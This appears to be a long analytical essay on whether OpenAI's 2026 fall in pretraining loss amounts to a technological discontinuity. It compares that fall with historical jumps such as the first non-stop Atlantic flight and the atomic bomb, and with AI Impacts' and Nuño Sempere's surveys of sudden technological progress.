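Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic on 4 December 2026, and METR added its reading of the curve to its earlier analysis. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That suggests the plateau was specific to OpenAI, as gw's explanation requires. But if both companies sped up in 2026, a backlog at one of them can't fully explain it. Both may have gained from newer chips, or from AI help with their research. The two companies use different test data, so their curves can be compared only loosely.

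#### Help from AI systems

OpenAI's researchers report that AI contributed to the newest models. According to 虎嗅, one said the key insight behind part of GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining came out of discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another said an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change to it.

The timing makes AI help a poor explanation for the start of the fall. OpenAI measured how often its agents could complete without help research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 23% of the time in March 2026, when the loss was already falling faster, and 46% of the time in October. The research behind Spud dates from the two years before March, when agents were weaker still. AI help could have mattered more for the later models, and its share of the improvement may be growing, but no published figure separates it from the other causes.

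#### Better data, or a flattering test

Developers may also have chosen their training text better. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. This explanation is hard to test with OpenAI's chart because the chart shows loss on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it improves at nothing else.

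The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection, and suspects that the shape of the chart may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Ivanov tested this on 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their losses on three mixtures of text written after all the models' training data: web pages, code and miscellaneous documents. The losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed whichever mixture he used.

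This weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it. Ivanov found that the correlation was less reliable for individual datasets, and OpenAI's codebase is a single dataset. He also compared models from many developers, whereas Ord's worry is about one company shifting its training towards code over time.

Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the break is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. The small size matters less because OpenAI tested every model on the same code. An unusually easy or hard file therefore affects all of them, and chance is unlikely to produce a steady fall across several models in a row.

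A change in how OpenAI splits text is another possible source of error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 pieces, and GPT-4o uses about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually has longer pieces, which are harder to guess. Suppose a file consists of 1,000 pieces, each with a loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new vocabulary splits the same file into 900 pieces, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per piece.

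The chart may not correct for this. If it does not, the models from GPT-4o onwards are better than they look next to GPT-4. If pieces were only 3% longer on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.88 on the old scale. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2024 would then have been faster than the chart shows, and the later break less sharp. But this change happened about two years before the loss began to fall quickly, so it can't have caused the fall.

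The backlog explanation fits the evidence best, with a growing contribution from AI help, though it is somewhat uncertain how much of the gain is specific to code. This explanation does not identify what OpenAI changed. The company has not published the new algorithms, and its chart leaves out training compute, which Raschka would like to see on the horizontal axis. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain or tell whether a single breakthrough comparable to the transformer caused the fall.

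### Why capability indexes show no matching break

If capability depends mainly on pretraining loss, scores should have started to rise much faster in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR finds no such acceleration in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index, which, like the ECI, combines results from many tests. Both indexes also rose from 2023 through 2025, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

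Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, so comparing them gives an idea of how large the missing effect is. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher on the ECI. If the lower loss accounted for all 10 points, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, but the best reasoning models gained only about 14. Some of the 10 points must have come from other improvements made in the nine months between the two models. But even if the lower loss accounted for just a quarter of the 10 points, the faster fall in loss should have added about 12 points a year to the earlier pace of ECI gains, nearly doubling it.

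The index is somewhat sensitive to loss. Ivanov found that loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores among his 19 models. By his figures, falling loss would account for about 6.4 of the 13.3 points that the best open-weight models gained each year.

Kaplan's point that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning explains the earlier half of the mismatch. According to Techkoll's summary of his evidence, large-scale reinforcement learning brought Anthropic's models large gains on the ECI and other measures, with almost no change in loss. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 shows the same pattern, so this part is fairly well settled.

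It is harder to explain why the indexes did not speed up once the loss began to fall. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an answer on 5 December 2026, in a note called *Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies*. According to Techkoll, they suggest that a model's score depends on the quality of its base model and on how efficiently it uses additional output. Both indexes let models write at length, within limits, before answering. A model with a mediocre base can therefore score well if it makes good use of a long chain of reasoning.

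Suppose one model needs 10,000 pieces of text to solve a problem and a newer one, with a better base, needs 1,000. If both are allowed 20,000, they get the same score. The better base makes the newer model faster and cheaper to run, but the index does not measure this.

OpenAI's other research offers some indirect support. According to 虎嗅, a study the company released on 10 November 2026 found that as pretraining loss falls, models get better at solving complex problems without writing out their reasoning. A more direct test would limit every model to the same short output and check whether scores rise sharply in 2026.

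The note also suggests that the balance between the two factors has shifted over time at OpenAI. For the indexes to have stayed on a straight line, gains from reasoning training would have had to slow at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. This would be a convenient coincidence but not an implausible one, because companies could not keep multiplying the compute for reasoning training indefinitely, and a company with limited chips and staff may return to pretraining when reasoning training becomes expensive to scale up. Such a shift would also explain why the slowdown that many expected in 2026 had not appeared in the ECI by June.

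METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports, and this one remains a hypothesis. The main alternative is that the fall in loss partly reflects a better fit to OpenAI's code, which would affect broad indexes less. The mathematical results are evidence that the fall was not only an improvement in predicting code, but they don't establish how much of it was general.

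虎嗅 reports that on 20 November 2026 Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, which he had solved with Claude. This result is at least as striking as OpenAI's, although Anthropic's loss curve bends less clearly. That makes it less likely that the sudden fall in loss was necessary for the wave of mathematical results in 2026.

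### Pachocki's forecasts

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He does not say what they will be, and thinks today's tests may not cover them. At the 2026 rate, a model would enter that range about five months after reaching 0.76 and reach the bottom of it about a month later. At the average rate since GPT-4, it would take about a year and a half to enter the range. If gw is right, the slower estimate is safer, because a backlog of research and unused compute eventually runs out.

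The forecast is hard to test. Pachocki matched the earlier losses to abilities after he had seen what the models could do, and OpenAI's models have gained some notable ability over almost every comparable interval. Unless he names an ability in advance, he could count nearly any new one as a success.

He also makes a bolder forecast by analogy with mathematics, where years of little success gave way to one solution after another. overfeed.news quotes him as saying that OpenAI "could conceivably" see "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. Wang goes further in the post that 虎嗅 summarises. He argues that AI research demands much less raw intelligence than solving the Riemann hypothesis, so models are already clever enough to automate it but still lack practical knowledge, infrastructure and experiments.

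The need for experiments may weaken the analogy. The Riemann proof came with about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Nobody can check a new pretraining method that way. Small tests understated the transformer's advantage, and the full value of a similar method would become clear only in a training run that takes months and occupies a large share of a company's chips. AI systems could propose such methods much faster than their developers can test them.

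## Two cases outside AI, the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the atomic bomb

No advance in AI has clearly been a large discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in June 1919, and the atomic bomb of 1945 both were. In each case, a technology had to pass a threshold on one measure before it could affect the record on another. Anyone who followed aviation could see aeroplanes approaching the range they needed, but the bomb depended on a discovery that almost nobody expected and on work that governments kept secret.

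### The Wright brothers and the years of disbelief

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, tested gliders for three years before they built a powered aeroplane. When their 1901 glider performed poorly, they concluded that some published figures for the lift of a wing were wrong. They built a small wind tunnel to get better figures and tested 38 wing surfaces in it, according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*, a short history from the American aviation regulator. Their 1902 glider gave the pilot control over climb, turn and roll, and it flew more than 600 feet. They then added propellers and a 12-horsepower engine. They made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

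Hardly anyone learned of the flight. Lancaster (2026), in *The Wright Brothers built this plane—and changed the world forever*, recounts that a Norfolk newspaper put the distance at three miles, a claim few people took seriously. The first full account of the brothers' work appeared in January 1905, in a journal for beekeepers. They kept improving the design in a cow pasture outside Dayton, where Wilbur flew about 24 miles that October and landed only because he had run out of fuel.

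The Wright brothers then stopped flying for more than two years because they feared that rivals would copy them. At first they asked buyers to sign a contract before seeing a flight or even a photograph. *Scientific American* complained that they were "hardly disposed to publish any substantiation" (quoted in Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, 2016). In February 1906 the *New York Herald* ran a headline asking whether they were "Fliers or Liars?"

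In May 1908 three reporters hid among the dunes near Kitty Hawk to watch the Wright brothers practise. One of them, Byron Newton of the *Herald*, had been sceptical but left convinced. Most other doubters changed their minds after 8 August, when Wilbur began flying before crowds near Le Mans in France. In Smithsonian magazine's *1908*, the Wrights' biographer Tom Crouch writes that when the year began, almost no one realised that the age of flight was already more than four years old. The machine at Le Mans had a second seat and a stronger engine, but it was a refined version of the 1905 machine. As with ChatGPT, the public reacted to a demonstration of something that had worked for some time.

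### How gradual progress broke the Atlantic record

After 1908 anyone could follow the aeroplane's progress in the newspapers. The table gives the record speed and the longest flight at several dates. The last column compares the record speed with 30 mph, the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909.

| Year | Record speed (mph) | Longest flight (miles) | Speed relative to the fastest liner |
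|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 30 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1905 | 38 | 24 | 1.3 |
| 1908 | 40 | 77 | 1.3 |
| 1910 | 68 | 363 | 2.3 |
| 1912 | 108 | 628 | 3.6 |
| 1914 | 135 | 1,181 | 4.5 |
| June 1919 | 163 | 1,884 | 5.4 |

The Wrights' first aeroplane was about as fast as a liner. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But an aeroplane could not compete for the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, because crossing in stages was too slow. In May 1919 the NC-4, an American flying boat that flew much faster than any ship, took 23 days to get from New York to Plymouth, England, with six stops, while a fast liner crossed the ocean in under five days.

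Two weeks later John Alcock and Arthur Brown took off from Newfoundland in a converted British bomber, with fuel tanks where the bomb racks had been. They came down in an Irish bog about 16 hours later. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts their speed at 106 knots (122 mph), roughly four times the liners' record of about 26 knots, and values the jump at 351 years of earlier progress. Those figures imply that ships had been gaining less than a quarter of a knot a year:

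(106 − 26) ÷ 351 ≈ 0.23 knots a year

This baseline is much firmer than the ones for image recognition or protein structure. Shipping companies competed for the Atlantic speed record, and AI Impacts has closely spaced results for 1841 to 1909. Grace considers the discontinuity robust.

Aeroplanes themselves did not leap in 1919. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in their speed until 1956. The Atlantic record jumped because sixteen years of progress in speed had not counted towards it, and then all of it counted at once. The longer range took to catch up, the larger the jump became. If aeroplanes had been able to cross in 1910, the fastest of them would have slightly more than doubled the liners' speed. (Alcock and Brown's bomber was slower than the record-holder of 1919, because it had to carry fuel for 1,900 miles.)

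Someone who watched range could have forecast the jump. Between the end of 1910 and June 1914 the longest flight grew from 363 to 1,181 miles, or by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that growth had continued, the range would have reached 1,600 miles after

ln(1,600 ÷ 1,181) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 0.9 years

which is the spring of 1915. Even the 1,900 miles that Alcock and Brown flew would have been within range by the end of that year. The forecaster could then have read off the approximate size of the jump from the speed of the aeroplanes of the day.

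Some people anticipated a flight across the Atlantic. In April 1913, when the longest flight was under 650 miles, the *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 for the first aeroplane crossing within 72 hours. By 1914 the American businessman Rodman Wanamaker had ordered two flying boats for an attempt. The First World War suspended the contest, but it also produced the bomber and engines used in the winning flight.

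The prize-givers could not have predicted from the range and speed of aeroplanes when they would replace ships. Two men in an open cockpit could take the record with a flight they barely survived, but regular passenger flights across the Atlantic did not begin until 1939.

### From "moonshine" to fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time. Physicists knew that nuclei held enormous amounts of energy, but they could release it only by firing particles at a target. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they produced.

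Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and thought of a way round the difficulty. The neutron, a particle James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could release two more, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work, and none of those he tried did. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping.

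That same week, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were writing up a strange result. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element with a little over half uranium's atomic weight. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they named fission. In March 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris reported that fission also releases neutrons, so uranium could be the element Szilard had been looking for before he gave up on a chain reaction.

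### Why a chain reaction has a threshold

Whether a chain reaction grows depends on a number called *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The number of neutrons is multiplied by *k* in each generation, so after *n* generations it has changed by a factor of *k*ⁿ. Values of *k* just below and just above 1 lead to completely different results:

| *k* | Neutrons after 1,000 generations, starting from a million |
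|---|---|
| 0.99 | 43 |
| 1 | 1 million |
| 1.0006 | 1.8 million |
| 1.01 | 21 billion |

If *k* is 0.99, almost no neutrons are left, but if *k* is 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start.

Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material without causing a fission, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Doubling each dimension of a block gives it eight times as much material but only four times as much surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. *k* therefore rises gradually as the block grows, but nothing remarkable happens until *k* passes 1. The amount of material needed to reach that point is the critical mass.

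Enrico Fermi's group approached the threshold in small steps. In 1941, at Columbia University, it stacked uranium oxide among blocks of graphite, which slow neutrons down and make them more likely to split uranium. The group calculated from its measurements that *k* would be only 0.87 even in a stack of unlimited size. Purer materials and better arrangements raised the figure. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, a much larger stack reached a *k* of about 1.0006 and became the first nuclear reactor. It produced half a watt. Fermi's group had measured its progress for more than a year, but an outsider looking only for a self-sustaining reaction would have seen none until that day.

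A bomb needs a far higher *k*. If *k* is 2 and a generation takes a hundred-millionth of a second, one neutron can start a chain reaction that splits about a kilogram of uranium in some 80 generations, or less than a millionth of a second. Because each generation releases twice as much energy as the one before, the last seven release 99% of the total. The energy blows the material apart, which stops the reaction. A bomb that blows apart ten generations too early therefore releases only about a thousandth of its potential energy. Much of the difficulty of designing a bomb lay in bringing the material together and keeping it together long enough.

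### How large the jump was

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Park (2023), in *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*, puts their yields at about 15,000 tons of TNT for Hiroshima and 21,000 for Nagasaki. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

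Specialists rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same work as one unit of its mass. According to Grace, chemical explosives had gone from about 0.5 on this scale to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes:

21,000 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 4,500

The rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings, or one every 500 years. The rise from 2 to 4,500 was about 11 more, which would have taken over 5,500 years at that pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates about 7,000 years from more detailed data, and still gets more than 3,000 if it leaves out early gunpowder or assumes a linear trend. The comparison slightly understates the jump, because the bomb's mass includes its casing and the figures for chemical explosives do not.

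The atomic bomb may not have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the figure for atomic bombs to $111,000. These estimates are rough and exclude delivery, and those for TNT also exclude the other parts of a conventional bomb. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that an atomic bomb needs one aircraft, while small bombs with the same total explosive power need many, and that aircraft and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. Including delivery costs might therefore show a jump in destruction per dollar.

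### Whether physics explains the suddenness

AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, thinks this gap does not explain the jump by itself, because a new technology often starts by making poor use of its advantage. Cars with jet engines can go much faster than ordinary cars, yet the first jet cars to take the lead were only slightly faster. The first atomic bombs could in principle have been no better than TNT, but Grace thinks the critical mass ruled this out. A device with too little material, or one that held it together too loosely, would have produced no nuclear explosion at all rather than a weak one.

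A reader commenting on the essay objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made from the impure plutonium that power reactors produce can start its reaction too early and release a small fraction of its energy. The US Army later had the Davy Crockett, a weapon with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. The reader suggested that no weak bomb came before those of 1945 because a full-strength bomb was not much harder to make, uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the military wanted powerful weapons. If so, circumstances contributed as much as physics to the suddenness of the jump.

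Another commenter replied that the jump was in power per unit of mass, and that by this measure the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. Its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms and was still some 400 times as powerful as the same mass of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb is better evidence, because its design was crude. It fired one piece of uranium into another, and less than one of its 64 kilograms of uranium split, but it was still about 3,400 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT.

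Physics therefore explains why almost any working bomb would have been a leap on this measure, but it doesn't fully explain why the first devices were usable weapons. Engineers normally build a clumsy version first to check the principle, as they did with the laser, which had little practical use at first. The Manhattan Project had good reason to skip this step, because it was in a hurry and the right kinds of uranium and plutonium were so hard to make that a demonstration device would have used up material for a weapon.

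The war also helps explain why the bomb came when it did. Grace notes that the project pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once, which accounted for about half its total cost, and that other countries later built bombs for much less. This suggests the United States paid heavily to get the bomb sooner. With a small budget and no war, the jump would probably have come years later, but it would have been about as large.

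### What outsiders could have foreseen

A forecaster extrapolating the trend in explosives would have expected them to be about twice as powerful as TNT in 1945. A physicist could have predicted the size of the jump much better. Almost as soon as she heard of Hahn's result, Meitner used atomic masses that other physicists had already measured to calculate how much energy fission releases. But before that result, nobody could have said when, or whether, anyone would find a way to release the energy. Forecasters could predict both the date and the size of the jump in aviation because the measure that limited aeroplanes was rising steadily and publicly, whereas there was no comparable trend towards fission in the 1930s.

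For about a year after the discovery of fission, outsiders could read almost everything the specialists knew. Physicists published around a hundred papers on fission in 1939. In February of that year, Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues to hold back results on neutrons. Fermi agreed reluctantly, but Joliot-Curie refused and published. American physicists did not set up a committee to review uranium papers before publication until 1940. One result they withheld was that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. German physicists tested less pure graphite, decided that graphite would not work, and relied on scarce heavy water.

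Other crucial work stayed secret from the start. As late as 1939, many physicists thought a bomb would need tonnes of uranium, far too much for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in England, calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, might be enough. Their figure was much too low, but it led the British government to take the idea seriously. The Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, 90% of it for building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. Most people first heard of the project on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

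The bomb's developers withheld measurements that would have changed outsiders' expectations, just as OpenAI withheld its loss figures until Pachocki published them in November 2026. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission and found that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. Without seeing any of their measurements, he correctly took their silence as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

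## How common such jumps are, and what the cases share

In a survey begun in 2015 and largely finished in 2020, AI Impacts judged that ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, including the atomic bomb and the first non-stop Atlantic flight. The survey gives a rough idea of how common such jumps are, but its researchers chose trends they thought might contain one.

### The AI Impacts survey

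AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made sudden jumps. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each suggestion it looked for a measure with usable historical data, so what it studied often depended on the available data. It left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

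The finished part covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, although Grace also gives the number as 37. The researchers found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Ten were large and robust, and five were robust but put the trend only ten to a hundred years ahead. The other 48 broke from trends so short, noisy or irregular that a departure was not very surprising.

The ten largest robust events appear below, with the sizes that AI Impacts calculated.

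| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
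| Non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the five smaller ones: the British warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the record-breaking Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai (2009).

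Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, and a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year. The 32% depends partly on how one divides the trends. The bomber that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 counts twice, once for carrying passengers and once for its potential to carry weapons. Four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

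Of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, 11 had a jump worth a century or more, robust or not. But none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, had a jump that large. Grace concluded in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought, while AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page about AI with human-level general abilities, describes jumps of more than ten years as rare on "natural and desirable" measures. Both statements may be true if most jumps occur in features that few people are working steadily to improve.

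### How the assumed trend changes the answer

The *Great Eastern*'s lead fell from about 400 years to 11 or 13 when Grace compared it with a hyperbola instead of an exponential trend. Both curves describe British warships, which had been almost as large as the world's largest ships, because AI Impacts had no long record of the latter. The formula for a hyperbola explains the difference:

size = A ÷ (T − t)

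Here *t* is the date, *T* is the date at which the curve becomes vertical, and A is a constant. Suppose *T* is 15 years away, so today's size is A ÷ 15. A ship five times as large, A ÷ 3, would be 12 years early if built today, because the curve reaches that size when three years remain. Even an infinitely large ship would be only 15 years early, so no ship could have been a large discontinuity on such a curve.

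AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) counts 17 jumps of ten years or more in the tonnage and weight of British warships if growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic. Assuming hyperbolic growth would also remove HMS *Warrior* from the list of robust jumps and move the *Great Eastern* from the large group to the moderate one.

The hyperbola fits the earlier ships better, but it would have been a bad forecast. It predicted unlimited growth by the late 1860s, and Grace's impression is that little happened for a while after that. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A curve can therefore make a jump look small in hindsight even if forecasters should not have trusted it.

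### A jump that began a faster rate

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show a different kind of jump. Mercury, the first one discovered, works only below 4.2 kelvins, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature then rose slowly for 75 years. A 1957 theory explained superconductivity well enough to win a Nobel Prize, and physicists took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvins.

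In 1986 researchers found one that worked at around that limit. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts it 26 years ahead of the trend, which Grace does not consider robust because the earlier record was uneven. The material surprised physicists because it was a ceramic that contained oxygen, and earlier researchers had concentrated on alloys. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvins the next year, and by 1988 the record was around 125.

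The large jump came with the 1987 material, but the 1986 discovery of a new family of materials made it possible. A specialist who recognised the importance of the 1986 discovery had about a year's warning, while someone who followed only the temperature record would have seen a modest improvement followed by a much larger one.

Grace found the same combination elsewhere. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the link could come from gaps in the data. Suppose a measure has been rising by 1 unit a year and starts to rise by 10, but the next recorded value is ten years later. That value will be 100 units higher, instead of the 10 the old trend predicted, so AI Impacts will count a jump of 90 years even though progress was smooth.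 Gaps can't explain the superconductor jump, because the record roughly tripled in about a year. They could explain some older cases, where the recorded values are decades or centuries apart.

The rate of progress can also change without a clear jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 a year afterwards, but AI Impacts found that no single record added as much as ten years of progress at the average rate since the first record.

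### A second estimate, from fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection bias of AI Impacts' search for jumps, which he had earlier worked on. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the technologies, or 24%, had jumps he called big, including aviation, printing, aluminium and radar.

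Sempere guessed that a closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That would be four in fifty, which he rounded up to about 10%. The big jumps came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. From this he estimated that a technology that will have such a jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of having it in any given year.

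The 10% and 32% figures come from samples chosen in different ways, so the gap between them does not mean that the two studies disagree. In a reply to Sempere, an AI Impacts researcher explained that the survey had filtered its cases in stages. Somebody suggested a technology, and the researchers gathered data and did calculations only if it looked promising at first. The 32% is the share of trends that passed this final test, out of those that had passed the earlier stages. Sempere started with technologies that had not been filtered this way.

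Eight technologies appear in both studies. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly having big jumps, and AI Impacts confirmed three of the eight as large and robust. If 3 in 7 of his 12 big jumps were confirmed, that would make about five in fifty technologies, close to his own guess. But eight cases is a very small sample, and people had suggested them to AI Impacts because they looked sudden.

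The AI Impacts researcher also pointed out that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it has more chances to produce a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere checked this in his data and found big jumps at a rate of 24% in both broad and narrow fields, though medium jumps were more common in broad ones. His figures are one person's quick judgements, and he suspects that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps.

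### Objections to both counts

AI Impacts acknowledges that people suggested these cases because they looked sudden, so it treats its 32% figure as a loose upper bound for other trends. The bias may be smaller than it sounds, because a reputation for suddenness turned out to be a poor guide to where jumps had occurred. Penicillin, for example, produced no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had a drug that worked about as well but was much more unpleasant to take. Grace adds that the researchers found many of the jumps where they were not specifically looking for them.

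Another objection is that people can make almost any event count as a jump by choosing the measure afterwards. AI Impacts therefore counted events as well as measures, so that ten similar measures of the same bomb would not add ten jumps to the total.

One of Sempere's readers made the opposite complaint, that with enough hindsight and enough variables, a historian can make anything look continuous. The reader thought it mattered little that a few specialists had watched a number rise if they did not know where it would lead, and that a better test was whether other large groups had time to react. The reader asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. He counted radar as a jump, even though it improved in small steps over several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast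 that German submarines soon became much less effective.

Both complaints identify a real weakness. The best protection is to choose the measure before looking at the data, and neither study did so. AI Impacts let the available data guide its choice, and Sempere did not settle on one measure for each technology. The reader's test is useful for judging how disruptive a change was, but a group can be taken by surprise because it was not paying attention.

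The early data are also poor. The height of the tallest known structure rose from 5 metres to 13 over seven thousand years, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. A single lost building from between those dates could make that jump much smaller. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, probably because nobody recorded the machines that came before them. Whitney's famous gin of 1793 looks only 10 to 25 years ahead.

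AI Impacts' answer is its test for robustness, which excluded all three gins. Grace expects that a more careful study would correct many details but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three of the ten large events. Sempere thinks the test is too strict because it also excludes real jumps with poor records, and he gives the printing press as an example. AI Impacts did measure a jump in book production after the press appeared, but it can't tell whether the press caused it, because it had only one figure for each century or half-century and nearby centuries without a new machine showed jumps almost as large.

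On this evidence, a reasonable estimate is that about one technology in ten has a jump of a century or more at some point in its history, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

### The cases compared

AlphaFold 2 was the only AI case to pass even the ten-year threshold on a plausible long baseline. The table lists all the AI cases alongside the flight and the bomb. ChatGPT appears with the transformer because most people first encountered that design through ChatGPT.

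| Case | What had built up, and who could see it | What the new step added | Size of the jump | Who foresaw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Convolutional networks, GPUs and labelled photographs, all public | Their combination at a larger scale, with dropout | Four to six years in error rate | Vision researchers had reason to doubt it |
| Transformer, 2017, and ChatGPT, 2022 | Attention and other components, in published papers | A design without recurrence, and later a free chat window | 1 to 2 BLEU points in 2017; a gain of under 10 times in small models and perhaps hundreds in large ones | Specialists saw its importance at once but not its full value; OpenAI did not expect the public's response |
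| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Protein databases and the use of correlated mutations, both public | Raw sequences and end-to-end training | 1 to 79 years, depending on the baseline; about eight by one specialist's forecast | Outside specialists did not |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Step-by-step prompting and training on a model's own solutions, both public | Reinforcement learning on a large scale | About nine months on the ECI, then more than twice the earlier rate | Few people noticed the faster rate as it began |
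| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2026 | Research and computing power inside the company | Unpublished | No single jump; two to seven years ahead after nine months | Outsiders learned of it afterwards |
| Atlantic flight, 1919 | The range and speed of aeroplanes, in the newspapers | Enough range to cross without stopping | 351 years in crossing speed, none in aeroplane speed | Anyone who followed range could have |
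| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Nuclear physics, public until about 1940 and then secret | A fission chain reaction in a usable weapon | About 7,000 years by weight, perhaps none by cost | Some physicists, but only after the discovery of fission |

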